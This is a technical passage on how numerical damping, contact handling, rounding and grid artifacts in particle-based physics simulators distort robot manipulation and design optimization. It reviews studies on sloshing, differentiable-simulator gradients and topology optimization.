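Πᵢⱼ = −α c μᵢⱼ / ρ, with μᵢⱼ = h (vᵢⱼ · rᵢⱼ) / (rᵢⱼ² + 0.01h²)

Here vᵢⱼ and rᵢⱼ are the particles' relative velocity and position, *c* is the artificial sound speed, *h* is half the kernel's reach, and α is a number the user picks, unrelated to the FLIP share. The small term 0.01h² prevents division by zero.

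In three dimensions, artificial viscosity behaves like a real viscosity of roughly αch/10 if the program applies it to all pairs of particles, and about half that if it applies it only to approaching pairs. Here c is the sound speed and h is the smoothing length. With α = 0.01, c = 14 m/s and h = 5 mm, αch/10 is 0.00007 m²/s, or 70 times the viscosity of water. Some users set α to 0.1 for a smoother simulation, which raises this to 700 times. A higher sound speed reduces compression but increases damping.

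Implicit solvers have the opposite relationship with the time step. They solve for forces at the end of each step, which lets the program take long steps without becoming unstable, but the simplest version, backward Euler, shrinks any vibration by a factor of

1 / √(1 + (ωΔt)²)

at each step, where ω is 2π times the frequency. A jelly that wobbles three times a second keeps 84% of its wobble after one second with steps of 1 millisecond, but only 17% with steps of 10 milliseconds. Real jelly loses some motion too, so a user could easily mistake this for the material's own softness. Bread dough, which hardly wobbles, is much less sensitive.

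Position-based solvers lose motion for a related reason. Suppose a particle circles the inside of a smooth bowl three times a second. At each step it overshoots into the wall, and the solver corrects its position. The solver then calculates the new velocity from the corrected path, which is slightly shorter and points slightly outwards. With steps of 0.016 seconds, the particle slows to less than one circuit per second within one second, even without friction. Shorter steps reduce the loss.

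### Carrying liquid in a damped simulator

When a robot starts to carry an 8 cm wide mug of water at 2 m/s², the water's surface tilts. Under steady acceleration, the water would settle about 8 mm above its resting level at the rear wall. If the acceleration starts suddenly, real water overshoots that height and can rise nearly twice as far, while water in a strongly damped simulator rises slowly to it without overshooting. If the mug is filled to 1 cm below the rim, the robot can spill real water with a motion that spills none in simulation.

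The simulated wave then dies out too quickly. An empirical formula for sloshing in rectangular tanks predicts that a wave in a mug that size takes about nine seconds to lose half its height. In the simulation, with the 1% PIC blend and quadratic weights, it takes about a second or less. If the robot makes a second move two seconds after the first, the real wave still has more than 80% of its height and can add to the new one, while the simulated wave has less than a third. A search for the fastest carry in the simulation therefore isn't rewarded for waiting for the water to settle or for timing the second move to cancel the wave.

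In *Knowing What You Carry*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how ignoring a liquid's motion affects decisions, using a simulated pickup truck carrying a tank 40% full of water. Their simulator, PLiMB, connects a FLIP liquid to a vehicle model so that each affects the other's motion. In each of 60 situations near the rollover limit, a planner chose among 8 to 16 drives. A drive counted as unsafe mainly if the difference between the loads on the left and right wheels reached 60% of the total.

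In 23 of the 60 situations, a planner that treated the water as a rigid block chose an unsafe drive when a safe one was available. A planner that simulated the same vehicle with a simplified moving liquid did so in 3. After Zhu and colleagues corrected each planner for its average error on separate runs, the rigid-block planner's count fell to 9 and the other's stayed at 3. A rigid block is the extreme case of damping, so these results show the direction of the error but not how large it would be with a typical solver.

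Another of their comparisons is closer to a damped simulator. A planner that modeled the liquid shifting with each turn but not sloshing made 28 avoidable unsafe choices, while one that used the same simplified vehicle model with sloshing made 20. After correction for average error, the counts fell to 18 and 17. Much of the harm therefore came from a steady underestimate of the load, which an engineer can correct only by comparing the model with an accurate reference.

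In a wider tank, the water's natural rocking frequency fell within the range that ordinary driving excites, and the rigid-block planner underestimated the peak load difference by 28 percentage points on average. In this tank, the best drive also depended on how the truck had moved earlier. Zhu and colleagues started pairs of runs with the truck in an identical state, but with calm water in one run and water still moving from an earlier manoeuvre in the other. The best drive differed between the two runs in 34 of 48 pairs, compared with about 12% in a check that measured random variation alone. In a simulator that damps sloshing within a second, the water in most of those pairs would start in nearly the same state in both runs.

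All of these counts rely on PLiMB being correct, so its accuracy matters. It uses 2% PIC, 2.5 cm cells and 240 steps a second, which works out at an effective viscosity about 500 times that of water. Damping falls steeply as waves get longer, so a wave across a tank 1 m wide should still lose only about 1% of its height per swing. The formula used for the mug gives about 0.4% for real water.

### Comparing simulated sloshing with experiments

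Zhu and colleagues also compared PLiMB's liquid with published experiments. In one, a machine rolled a tank back and forth while sensors measured the water hitting its wall. The simulated impacts came at nearly the right time, but the push on the wall in each cycle was 1.83 times the measured value. With a conventional grid-based fluid solver it was 2.0 times the measured value, so the error isn't specific to FLIP.

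In the other experiment, the tank could roll freely and the water's sloshing helped slow it. The simulated tank rolled 37% further than the real one, and its motion lagged by 28 degrees of a cycle, with similar results on different grids. The simulated water therefore took too little energy out of the tank, perhaps because it sloshed too weakly, moved at the wrong moment or lost too little energy in breaking waves. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't directly measure numerical damping. Overestimating the roll would make a planner too cautious. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the full truck with its tank against a physical vehicle.

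They also fitted a pendulum to the simulated liquid's response, and for the standard tank the fit implies that each swing loses about a quarter of its height. The 0.4% for real water comes from a formula for gentle waves, so the difference doesn't show that the solver is at fault. The fit used sideways accelerations of up to 5 m/s², strong enough to throw the water against the walls, and real water also loses a lot of energy that way.

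### Pouring, and scores that reward stillness

Damping affects a pour mainly before the water leaves the jug. Inside the jug and at the lip, fast water slides past slower water and the walls, and averaging their velocities slows it down. Once the stream is in the air, the transfers preserve its total momentum, so damping doesn't change its average velocity. Water that leaves the lip horizontally at 0.5 m/s and falls 20 cm lands 10 cm away. If damping reduces the speed to 0.4 m/s, it lands 8 cm away. A policy trained on the slower jet puts the cup 2 cm too close, so the centre of the real stream lands half a centimetre inside the rim of a cup 5 cm wide.

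Simulated pours also end too cleanly. When a robot turns a real jug upright, the remaining water rocks back and can spurt over the lip again, and the last of it drips. A damped liquid doesn't rock, and a simulation with 5 mm particles can't represent a drip smaller than 0.125 ml. Strong numerical viscosity may also slow the draining, so a policy might learn to hold the jug tilted for too long. Splashes shrink for the same reason as swirls. They consist of small groups of particles moving differently from their neighbours, and averaging removes those differences.

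A simulated pour can also be too smooth because the simulation leaves out air, not because of damping. A bottle with a narrow neck glugs because air has to enter as water leaves, and Boyd and Bridson report in *MultiFLIP for Energetic Two-Phase Fluid Simulation* that simulating the liquid alone can't reproduce this. Fixing it requires simulating the air, since the pour would still be smooth with a less damped transfer.

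Many scoring rules for carrying and pouring tasks subtract points for spilled particles and for water still moving at the end, so the same robot motion scores higher in a more damped simulator. An engineer who compares solver settings by how often training succeeds will tend to choose the damped ones, and so will an automatic search that can adjust viscosity, PIC share or time step along with the motion. Tracking the liquid's total energy at each step would show how much of the settling is caused by the solver.

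*Sloshing suppression with a controlled elastic baffle via deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller trained in SPH to reduce sloshing by moving a flexible plate. Excess damping matters especially here because artificial viscosity also reduces sloshing. Running the same tank with the plate held still shows how much of the reduction comes from the controller in that simulator. It doesn't show whether the controller would work in water where waves last longer and a badly timed plate movement could strengthen them. Testing that requires running the controller again with a smaller α or in a real tank.

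## What do gradients through a particle simulator tell an optimizer?

The gradient from a differentiable simulator measures how the simulated outcome responds to small changes in the robot's actions, including the part caused by numerical errors. If simulated water loses speed too quickly, for example, the gradient understates how much further a faster push would send real water. Gradients can also have errors of their own. A September 2026 study found a gradient whose sign depended on the order in which the computer added numbers.

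### Carrying a gradient backward

A simulation is a chain of steps. If s₀ is the starting state of all the particles and aₖ the action at step *k*, each step computes sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, aₖ). A loss *L*, a number that the optimizer tries to lower, measures how far the final state is from the goal. The program runs the chain forward once and then works backward from the loss, a procedure called reverse-mode differentiation:

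λₖ = (∂F/∂sₖ)ᵀ λₖ₊₁

∂L/∂aₖ = (∂F/∂aₖ)ᵀ λₖ₊₁

Here λₖ is the sensitivity of the loss to each number in the state at step *k*. The first line carries that sensitivity back one step, and the second converts it into a gradient for the action taken at that step.

Suppose a blob of water slides along a level tray for one second, simulated in 100 steps, and the solver's damping removes 1% of its speed at each step. The sensitivity of distance to speed is zero at the end, when extra speed can no longer affect the distance. It is 0.0099 seconds one step earlier, 0.0197 seconds two steps earlier, and 0.63 seconds at the start. Starting 0.1 m/s faster therefore carries the water 6.3 cm further. Without damping, the sensitivity at the start would be 1 second and the gain 10 cm. An optimizer with a target distance of 50 cm chooses a starting speed of 0.8 m/s. Without damping, that speed would carry the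 water 80 cm.

The gradient can also lead an optimizer to overfill the 200 ml cup. At 203 ml it still points toward pouring more, because the compressed water hasn't reached the rim.

This method is appealing because one backward pass gives the gradient for every action at once, whereas nudging each action separately takes one run per variable. For a path of 300 steps with six numbers per step, nudging would take 1,801 runs, including one with no changes. The backward pass needs the states from the forward run, so programs save a few of them and recompute the rest to limit memory use.

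### Which kind of search is likelier to find an artifact?

Reinforcement learning usually works without simulator gradients, so it finds an artifact only when one of its random actions triggers it.

The spoon with the 2 mm floor leaks only above about 1.1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, a slightly faster scoop still doesn't leak, so the gradient gives no information about the leak. But a policy whose speed varies around 0.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s exceeds 1.1 m/s in about one action in 740. That happens about 66 times in 49,000 simulation steps, the size of one training round in the food-spreading work of Zhang and colleagues. If the leak fills the spoon, the policy can learn to use it.

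That argument assumes that one fast action is enough to cause the leak. If the spoon has to stay above 1.1 m/s for ten steps in a row and its speed varies independently at each step, random variation will practically never cause it. An exploit that needs small coordinated changes to hundreds of actions is also hard to find by trial, because the effect of each change is hard to distinguish from the effects of the other random variations. A single gradient computation gives the effect of a small change to each action.

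Gradient-based optimizers are therefore probably more likely to find errors that change the score smoothly, such as compression, damping and contact at a distance. Reinforcement learning is probably more likely to find errors that appear only past a threshold, such as leaks and tears, if a few unusual actions trigger them. Starting a gradient-based optimizer from many different motions narrows this difference. None of the studies discussed here tested this directly by running both methods on the same task with a known simulation error.

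### No gradient without contact

While a rolling pin moves through the air, small changes to its path don't affect the dough. The gradient of the dough's shape with respect to the pin's path is therefore zero, so it can't guide the optimizer to move the pin towards the dough.

PlasticineLab partly solves this by softening contact, so that a tool acts on dough from a distance. With the fading factor α at 200 per metre, the contact correction is 2% of its full strength at 2 cm. At 10 cm it is about two billionths, which is lost to rounding when added to an ordinary 32-bit velocity. PlasticineLab's score therefore also rewards the tool for being close to the material. Softened contact is itself an artifact, though, so an optimizer could settle on a motion that presses the dough without the tool quite reaching it. Replaying the motion with a larger α would expose that.

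A gradient can also vanish in the code around the simulator. *DDBot* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a digging robot whose shovel moves at a fixed speed, so a deeper dig takes more steps. The number of steps has to be whole, and a program can't differentiate through rounding. If the program divides the depth by the unrounded number of steps, each step has the same length whatever the depth, so the computed gradient for depth is zero even though depth changes the hole. DDBot divides by the rounded number instead, which gives a usable gradient.

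### Gradients that grow without bound

The backward pass multiplies the sensitivity by a new matrix at every substep, so small changes compound. DDBot's simulator takes 20 substeps per step, so a 311-step dig has 6,220. If each substep multiplied the sensitivity by 1.015, the total would be about 10⁴⁰, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. If each shrank it by 1.5%, it would end up close to zero.

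Yang and colleagues plotted this growth for simulated soil. The gradients rose sharply within the first 100 substeps of the backward pass and eventually became infinite or undefined.

Some of the growth may be physical. A grain balanced on top of a heap can roll either way, so a tiny change in the dig can move it several centimetres. Stiff contacts and small numerical errors can add to the growth. Either way, a gradient of 10³⁰ is of little use even if computed correctly, because it describes the effect of a change far too small for a robot to make.

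DDBot tests three ways of limiting the growth of gradients: clipping each component to between -10,000 and 10,000, dividing all components by a power of ten, and dividing them by the gradient's overall length. Clipping worked best for fitting the properties of the soil and sand, but it also changes the gradient's direction. If a gradient's two components are 2,000,000 and 5,000, clipping turns them into 10,000 and 5,000, so the second goes from 1/400 of the first to half of it. The program clips particle and grid quantities inside the backward pass, so the resulting gradient is no longer the exact sensitivity of the simulated outcome, though it may still point in roughly the right direction.

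### Gradients with the wrong sign at contact

A collision in a simulator happens at a particular time step, and the gradient does not account for the collision moving one step earlier or later. Suppose a particle moves towards a wall at 2 m/s, bounces back at the same speed, and the run ends at a fixed time. If the particle starts 0.1 mm further from the wall, it arrives later and should finish 0.1 mm nearer to it.

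With 1-millisecond steps, the simulated particle moves 2 mm per step, and the program reverses its velocity at the first step at which it is inside the wall. A shift of 0.1 mm usually doesn't change which step that is. The particle then travels the same distances in and out as it would without the shift and finishes 0.1 mm further from the wall, so the gradient has the wrong sign.

The simulation itself is roughly right. Each time the starting point moves back by 2 mm, the bounce comes one time step later and the final position jumps 4 mm towards the wall. The particle finishes closer to the wall by the correct amount when averaged over many such jumps. Shorter time steps make the jumps smaller and more frequent, but the slope of the final position between jumps stays wrong.

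MPM contact that only cancels the inward velocity has a milder version of this fault. The particle stops wherever the program first finds it inside the wall, so in the gradient, starting 0.1 mm further away makes it stop 0.1 mm less deep, when it should stop at the wall's surface in both cases. Neighbouring particles and the blending on the grid blur the effect. A program can reduce it by computing the moment of impact within the step, or by using a contact spring soft enough that the collision lasts many steps, although soft springs let particles leak past the wall's surface.

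### Averages that leave out jumps

When a policy chooses its actions partly at random, the optimizer has to estimate how changing the policy would change the average score. It can average the simulator's gradients over many runs, or ignore those gradients and compare the scores of runs whose actions happened to differ. Xing, Luk and Oh (2024) explain both methods in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation*, following a 2022 paper by Suh, Simchowitz, Zhang and Tedrake on whether differentiable simulators give better policy gradients. Comparing scores gives the right answer on average, under mild conditions, but individual estimates vary a lot. Averaging gradients can give the wrong answer however many runs are used, because the gradient of a single run leaves out sudden jumps in the score.

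Suppose a score gives one point per millilitre poured and subtracts 50 points if the cup overflows at 200 ml. The pours average 195 ml, with a standard deviation of 5 ml. The gradient is +1 point per millilitre in every run, so the average gradient is also +1 and the optimizer pours more. But raising the average pour by a millilitre makes about another 5% of the pours overflow, which lowers the average score by 2.4 points, for a net loss of 1.4 points.

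Published tasks contain such jumps. In a water-carrying task that Xing and colleagues use, the part of the score for being near the target doubles when the container comes within 14 cm. If the container is 15 cm away and its position varies by about 1 cm, the average gradient is about 0.7 points per metre, but the average score changes by about 27 points per metre.

### Rounding errors that reverse a gradient

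The failures above occur even with exact arithmetic. In *On the Numerical Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation*, Yang and colleagues examined the effects of inexact arithmetic. Their two test cases were a tool pressing playdough, with 218 to 876 particles and 94 steps, and a shovel scooping sand from a box, with 27,440 particles and up to 311 steps. In both, an optimizer adjusted the simulated material's properties until its shape matched a measured one.

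A graphics processor adds up particle contributions in an order that varies between runs, and this changes the result because the computer rounds after every addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million eight times leaves 100 million, while adding the eight ones together first gives 100,000,008. In the simulator, the first differences between identical runs were about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit, and later steps amplified them.

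Poisson's ratio describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. In the 311-step sand case, the gradient for this ratio averaged +1.29 over repeated runs on the graphics processor. A reference run on a single processor thread, which always adds in the same order, gave −7.99. An optimizer moves against the gradient to lower the loss, so it would reduce Poisson's ratio in the first case and raise it in the second.

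The reference is repeatable but not necessarily correct, because it also rounds and adds in only one of many possible orders. If the order alone can reverse the sign, neither number reliably shows which way the optimizer should go.

The study's remedy is to convert each contribution to a whole number of tiny units before adding, because whole numbers add exactly. In units of one eighth, 1.25, 0.875 and 1.5 become 10, 7 and 12, which add up to 29 units, or 3.625, in any order. The researchers repeated five of their configurations, and each gave identical states and losses every time. In a separate test, the largest error in the mass at a grid node was about seven times smaller than in the best of eight ordinary runs. Exact repetition would make a replay test easier to interpret, since any change in the score would come from the change the researcher made, but it doesn't fix a gradient that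 is misleading for another reason.

**Checking a gradient with finite differences.** Programmers usually check a gradient by raising and lowering one parameter slightly, running the simulation for each value, and dividing the difference in loss by the difference in the parameter. In the playdough case with 32-bit arithmetic, the difference in loss was 93 to 806 times as large as the spread among identical runs in two-step simulations, but only 2 to 14 times as large in simulations of ten steps or more. The table shows how well the check agreed with the backward pass in 64-bit arithmetic.

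| Steps simulated | Largest disagreement | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0015% | 25 s |
| 5 | 0.003% | 38 s |
| 10 | 0.003% | 59 s |
| 20 | 34% | 99 s |
| 40 | 27% | 178 s |

At 20 and 40 steps, the check for the worst parameter also didn't converge as the researchers made the change in the parameter smaller, so the disagreement doesn't show which of the two gradients was wrong. A two-step check can still catch mistakes in the code that differentiates each operation, but it provides little evidence about the gradient over the whole 94-step press, and even less about a 311-step dig.

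The sand case provides a cruder check, because the program tried steps both along and against the computed direction and kept the best. The best step went against the computed direction in 14 of 58 updates in 32-bit arithmetic and in 13 of 42 in 64-bit, so the extra precision didn't prevent these reversals. Some of them may have happened because the steps were too long for a bumpy loss, even where the gradient was locally correct.

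The study also compared four losses on the playdough. Two matched each simulated point to the nearest measured point and each measured point to the nearest simulated one. The other two paired the points one to one. For each kind of matching, one loss used all the particles and the other used only those on the visible surface. The researchers then judged the results with a separate measure, the difference in surface height summed over a grid of 1,024 squares.

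| Loss | Updates that lowered the loss | Height error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point, all particles | 97.5% | 3,738 mm |
| One-to-one pairs, all particles | 67.5% | 3,699 mm |
| Nearest point, surface only | 53.8% | 3,711 mm |
| One-to-one pairs, surface only | 57.5% | 3,709 mm |

The loss that fell most often ended with the largest height error, so a steadily falling loss isn't proof of a better match. But the best and worst results differ by about 1%, or 0.04 mm per square, and each comes from only two starting points, so they don't establish which loss is best.

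The surface losses have another weakness, because they use only the highest particle in each square. In one case, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic changed which particles were highest, and the loss changed by 0.5%. Many of the improvements the optimizer accepted were smaller than that, so some of its apparent progress could come from changes in which particles the loss used.

The study covers two motions, one simulator and one contact method, and it optimizes only material properties. Yang and colleagues expect similar problems when optimizing robot motions, because the same operations connect the actions to the loss. That is plausible for actions early in a motion, whose effects pass through all the later steps. Only a few steps separate the last actions from the loss, so their gradients are probably much more reliable.

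### What the digging robot did with rough gradients

DDBot, from the same four researchers, is a robot arm with a 3D-printed shovel that digs in a 28 cm square box filled to a depth of 7 cm with sand or soil. A person dug three holes in each material, and a camera recorded their shapes as targets. The optimizer then searched for motions that would make the simulated surface match each target.

Yang and colleagues computed the loss at 100 evenly spaced values of each dig setting. The loss curves were rugged, and the gradient often changed sign near the best values. When fitting material properties, an optimizer with a fixed step size sometimes reached a good solution and then moved away from it.

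The remedy was a line search. Before each update, the program simulates five step sizes, from a tenth to twice the normal step, and keeps the one with the lowest height error. The gradient then only has to give a rough direction, because the simulations determine the step size. A line search doesn't guard against artifacts, since it tests each step in the same simulator.

The researchers also reduced the problem from more than 1,800 numbers to five. Instead of choosing every small movement, the optimizer sets the shovel's starting position, tilt, depth, push angle and push distance. On the soil tasks, this worked better than optimizing the whole path directly, with one exception, where the direct method reached the lowest loss with what the paper calls a "highly drastic and irregular trajectory". They consider the low loss an accident. They didn't report replaying the motion with finer particles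 or trying it on the robot, so it's unclear whether it exploited an error. The five-number skill can't produce such a motion, which probably protects it from some exploits.

A gradient-free evolutionary search did about as well as the gradient method with the same five numbers and about the same 20 minutes of computing, so gradients gave little advantage on a problem this small. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning method, did badly, but it had only 200 practice digs, far fewer than such methods normally get.

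The robot then dug the six holes with the best skills, without further adjustment. Based on the measurements of each hole, the centres were off by an average of 7 mm in one direction and 6 mm in the other. Depth was off by an average of 2.5 mm, for targets of 7 to 24 mm, and area by 9 cm², for targets averaging 37 cm². The paper reports slightly different averages of 6 mm in both directions and 10.8 cm² for area. The worst hole covered 78 cm², compared with a target of 47 cm².

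These results show that clipped gradients and a line search can find digs that work in real sand and soil. But the real holes were compared only with the targets, so the results don't show how much of the error came from the simulator and how much from the optimizer.

### Borrowing a motion from a smoother material

Simulated sand is harder to differentiate through than simulated liquid because its grains switch between holding together, sliding and separating, and each switch changes how they respond to a push. One workaround is to optimize the motion in an easier material and then use it in sand.

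Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AutomaChef*, did this for a robot that scoops grains with a spoon, carries them and pours them out. They optimized each part of the task with simulated liquid, whose gradients are usually more stable, and used the resulting motions as demonstrations for reinforcement learning on simulated grains. Ordinary SAC trains on a store of recent experience and discards the oldest entries, so they kept the demonstrations in a second store to let the policy continue learning from them.

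The liquid motions for scooping and pouring scored poorly when Wei and colleagues tried them directly on grains. The carrying motion spilled none, which they suggest may be due to friction between the grains. After training on grains, the policies that had learned from demonstrations scored 111 for scooping and 60 for carrying, while ordinary SAC scored −74 and −73. In pouring, another standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), earned a higher total reward than the demonstration-trained policy (475 against 222), but its results varied more and it scored lower on a separate measure of whether the grains reached the target.

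A motion that a robot takes directly from a liquid simulation relies on how liquid behaves. For example, liquid flows into a submerged spoon by itself, while a spoon has to be pushed under grains. The motion's reliance on liquid matters less when it serves only as a demonstration, because the policy is then rewarded for how it handles grains. The demonstrations still influence which motions the policy tries during training. They never include a heaped spoon, because liquid can't form a heap, and the policy may not discover one in its 80,000 to 100,000 training steps. Carrying liquid is a stricter test than carrying grains, because a spoon tilted by 20 degrees spills liquid but keeps most of a pile of grains that slides only at 30 degrees.

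Training on grains also can't remove an error that both simulations share. For example, the simulator does not appear to stop the spoon from moving through the container, and a penalty in the score discourages this. Wei and colleagues write that if the penalty is too low, the agent passes through the container to complete the task, but they don't say how often this happened. The flaw is missing physics rather than a numerical error, and the agent's behavior fits the expectation that reinforcement learning finds such flaws by trial.

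The researchers replayed the best simulated motions on a robot arm with salt, sugar and flour, and every trial succeeded. A trial counted as a success if grains visibly moved to the target container and the spoon hit neither container. They didn't measure how much arrived, so a motion that spilled much of its load could still have passed.

### Reinforcement learning with simulator gradients

Xing and colleagues combine the two kinds of search in a method called SAPO. SAPO trains a policy with simulator gradients but carries them back through only 32 steps of a 300-step episode. In the dough and water tasks, each step has 40 substeps, so the gradients pass through 1,280 substeps instead of 12,000. A second network, the critic, estimates how much the policy will score after the 32 steps. The critic learns from actual scores, so it can supply some of the information about jumps that the gradients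 leave out.

SAPO also rewards entropy, which means keeping its actions varied. The researchers expected this to smooth the optimization problem, since the optimizer then averages its gradients over a wider range of actions. The table shows the final scores on their three MPM tasks, where higher is better. Analytic policy gradient (APG) and short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC) are earlier reinforcement-learning methods that use simulator gradients.

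| Method | Simulator gradients | Flattening dough | Flipping dough in a robot hand | Carrying water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 81.2 | 7.3 | 27.3 |
| SAC | No | 83.0 | 4.6 | 28.2 |
| Trajectory optimization | Yes | 81.5 | 27.3 | 27.0 |
| APG | Yes | 86.9 | 38.2 | 26.3 |
| SHAC | Yes | 86.8 | 32.7 | 21.7 |
| SAPO | Yes | 100.4 | 90.0 | 30.6 |

Gradients helped most in the flipping task, where the policy has to coordinate 24 joints. In the water-carrying task, the three older gradient methods scored lower than both gradient-free methods. All the methods had the same number of simulation steps, but a step with a gradient takes more computation, so the comparison doesn't show which method is fastest.

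Entropy accounted for only part of the improvement. On the flipping task, SHAC scored 33. Xing and colleagues raised the score to 56 by changing the policy's form, the critics and the training settings, and then to 90 by adding the entropy terms.

All of these scores come from the simulator that trained the policies, so they can't show whether SAPO found better skills or exploited the simulator's errors more effectively. The water's stiffness implies a sound speed of about 7.6 m/s, which would make the bottom of a 10 cm column 1.7% too dense. In the flattening task, the score depends on the mean and spread of the dough particles' heights. Squeezing the dough into less volume would therefore raise the score, just as spreading it out would, and the rolling pin meets no resistance. The researchers report that SAPO's policy spread the dough across the ground, so squeezing is unlikely to explain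 the whole score. They didn't replay the motions with more particles or a finer grid, or test them on a robot, which couldn't observe the particle positions that the policies use.

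## Which optimizers are known to have used such errors?

The best-documented case of an optimizer using an error in a particle method comes from structural design, where a program chose where to put material in a beam. In a few other cases, researchers recomputed the finished solution without the suspected error and compared the scores. More often, they noticed odd behaviour and explained it without that test. The evidence is weaker still for the overfilled cup, the spoon that fills through its floor and the dough that tears too early, which are inferred from how the solvers work rather than from observing an optimizer.

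### Islands of material that count as connected

Topology optimization is a search for the best layout of a limited amount of material, such as where to leave holes in a bracket. *Lagrangian-Eulerian Multi-Density Topology Optimization with the Material Point Method* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses MPM for this search. In one problem, the design space is a rectangle 4 m long and 1 m high, fixed at its left edge, with a 4 N load spread along the top. Material may fill 40% of the space. The score is compliance, the elastic energy the load stores in the structure, so a lower score means a stiffer beam.

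The grid has 400 by 100 cells. Each cell has four fixed points, each with its own density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The optimizer adjusts a separate set of movable particles, and an SPH kernel converts their positions and densities into densities at the fixed points. Four densities per cell allow details half a cell wide, while the computationally demanding calculation stays on the coarse grid.

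That calculation only finds how far each grid node moves, and it interpolates between the nodes. Suppose one of the four points in every 1 cm cell is solid and the rest are empty. The real object would be a set of 5 mm squares separated by 5 mm of air, and it couldn't carry any load. But neighbouring cells share nodes, so the simulated squares behave like a continuous sheet with a quarter of the stiffness of solid material. Separate lumps of dough stick together in MPM for the same reason.

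Islands improve the score because the program computes a high stiffness for little material. These programs usually make stiffness proportional to the cube of density, to discourage partly dense material, which nobody can manufacture. A region with a uniform density of one quarter then gets 1/64 of the solid stiffness. If the same material gathers at one point in each cell, the computed stiffness is 1/4 of the solid value. Straight bars of real material could match that in one direction, but no real structure could match it in every direction at once. For a flat sheet with a Poisson's ratio of one third, the theoretical limit on stiffness in every direction is about 1/10 of the solid value when a quarter of the space is filled.

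Li and colleagues check a finished design by recomputing its compliance on a grid with cells half as wide, so that each point has its own cell and separate islands of material no longer share nodes. This is a replay test applied to a shape instead of a motion. The table shows their reported compliance values for the 4 m beam.

| Design | Grid used in the search | Grid twice as fine |
|---|---|---|
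| With their remedy for islands | 0.00785 | 0.00839 |
| Without the remedy | 0.0602 | 0.0078 |

Without the remedy, the optimizer left many isolated blobs in the beam, and the compliance computed on the two grids differs by a factor of almost eight. The two printed values are probably swapped, because the coarse grid gives the higher compliance, and a disconnected beam should look stiff on the coarse grid and weak on the fine one. If they are swapped, then on the coarse grid used for the search, the beam with blobs scored 0.5% better than the beam optimized with the remedy, and on the fine grid it scored more than seven times worse. If they aren't, the optimizer finished with a design far worse by its own measure than the one it found with the remedy, which is hard to explain. The case for exploitation depends on the swap, although the paper's description of the blobs supports it.

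Refining the grid also changes the compliance of a valid design, so some difference between grids is normal. Across the five problems that Li and colleagues solved with their remedy, compliance changed by between −0.6% and +7%. A change of this size can still affect a conclusion. In one problem, the new method's compliance on the search grid was 6% lower than a conventional method's on the fine grid. When both designs were evaluated on the fine grid, their compliances were practically equal, at 0.05054 and 0.05055.

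### Removing the islands

To prevent this, the program lists the points above a density threshold during the search, links neighbours along each grid axis, and computes stiffness from only the largest connected group. An isolated blob then uses up the material allowance without making the beam stiffer. The threshold starts low and rises towards 1, which also forces each point in the final design to be either solid or empty.

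This filter misses one kind of gap, where two branches of the same connected structure come very close without touching and the grid joins them. After the search, the program therefore looks for pairs of points that are close in space but far apart along the material, and fills in the shortest path between them. Li and colleagues say this filling is rarely needed.

A simpler alternative is to give each cell a single density, which prevents gaps inside a cell. In their comparison on a smaller beam, this raised compliance by 12% on the fine grid.

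They also prevented another possible exploit. If density could exceed 1, an optimizer could overlap movable particles to make material stiffer than the real material. Under the cube rule, a density of 1.2 would give 73% more stiffness. The program caps density at 1, and the gradient drops to zero just above the cap, so the optimizer gains nothing by adding more overlap.

One remaining error was that some thin branches in a beam under a very heavy load overlapped slightly as they bent, because the program had no reliable contact model. Filling the empty space with weak material pushed the branches apart, but Li and colleagues warn that filler that is too stiff can provide unrealistic support. They don't report whether the overlap improved the score.

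### Checkerboards in finite-element design

Engineers ran into a larger version of this problem in the 1990s, in programs that assign one density to each element of a finite-element mesh. The optimizer sometimes fills an area with a chessboard pattern of solid and empty squares. The solid squares touch only at their corners, where a real object would have almost no strength. In the simulation, the corners are shared nodes that transmit force, so the pattern looks stiff. Li and colleagues call such designs "optimal mathematically but meaningless in reality".

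Koga, Koga and Homma (2013), in *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures*, reproduced the effect on a beam of 80 by 40 elements, fixed at one end and loaded at the other. Checkerboards covered more of the beam than uniform material did, and the beam scored slightly better than one without them. The checkerboards appeared where shear stress was high, which fits the explanation for islands. Shear pulls material along one diagonal and squeezes it along the other, and straight bars in a single direction can't resist both.

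The usual remedy is a filter, which Sigmund introduced in 1994. Koga and colleagues average each element's gradient with those of its neighbours, so the optimizer can't make one element solid and the next empty without affecting both. With a filter radius of 1.3 elements, the checkerboards disappeared. Koga and colleagues didn't recompute the checkerboard beam on a finer mesh, so their experiment shows that the pattern improves the score but doesn't measure how weak the beam really is.

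For that measurement, a replay has to keep the old design and change only the mesh. Repeating the whole search on a finer mesh can change the design too. When Koga and colleagues did so, the optimizer produced a different layout, partly because a filter radius set in elements covers half the distance when the elements are half as wide.

Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ran a conventional finite-element method with a narrower filter, which brought back checkerboards in both three-dimensional problems. On the finer grid, those designs had 2% and 4% higher compliance than those from the wider filter. But one of the two-dimensional beams also had 4% higher compliance with the narrower filter, and they report no checkerboards there, so the checkerboards may not be responsible for the increase.

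### Newer design programs that use MPM

Soft robots have made MPM more attractive for design, because their bodies bend too far for a mesh. Wang (2025), in *Co-design of materials, structures and stimuli for magnetic soft robots*, optimizes the shape of small rubbery robots, the direction of magnetization in each part and the magnetic field that drives them. Each particle has a number between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). To prevent checkerboards and very thin features, the program replaces each number with an average over nearby particles, weighted by

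1 − distance/R

where R is the filter radius. A second function then pushes values above one half towards solid and the rest towards empty.

If the radius R is twice the particle spacing, the filter removes a lone solid particle in an empty area (average 0.24) and fills a one-particle hole in solid material (average 0.76), but it keeps a gap three particles wide. If the particles start half a grid cell apart, the material on either side of that gap is two cells apart, and the quadratic weights in Wang's program can still connect particles at that distance. To prevent false connections, R therefore has to be large compared with the grid cells as well as the particle spacing.

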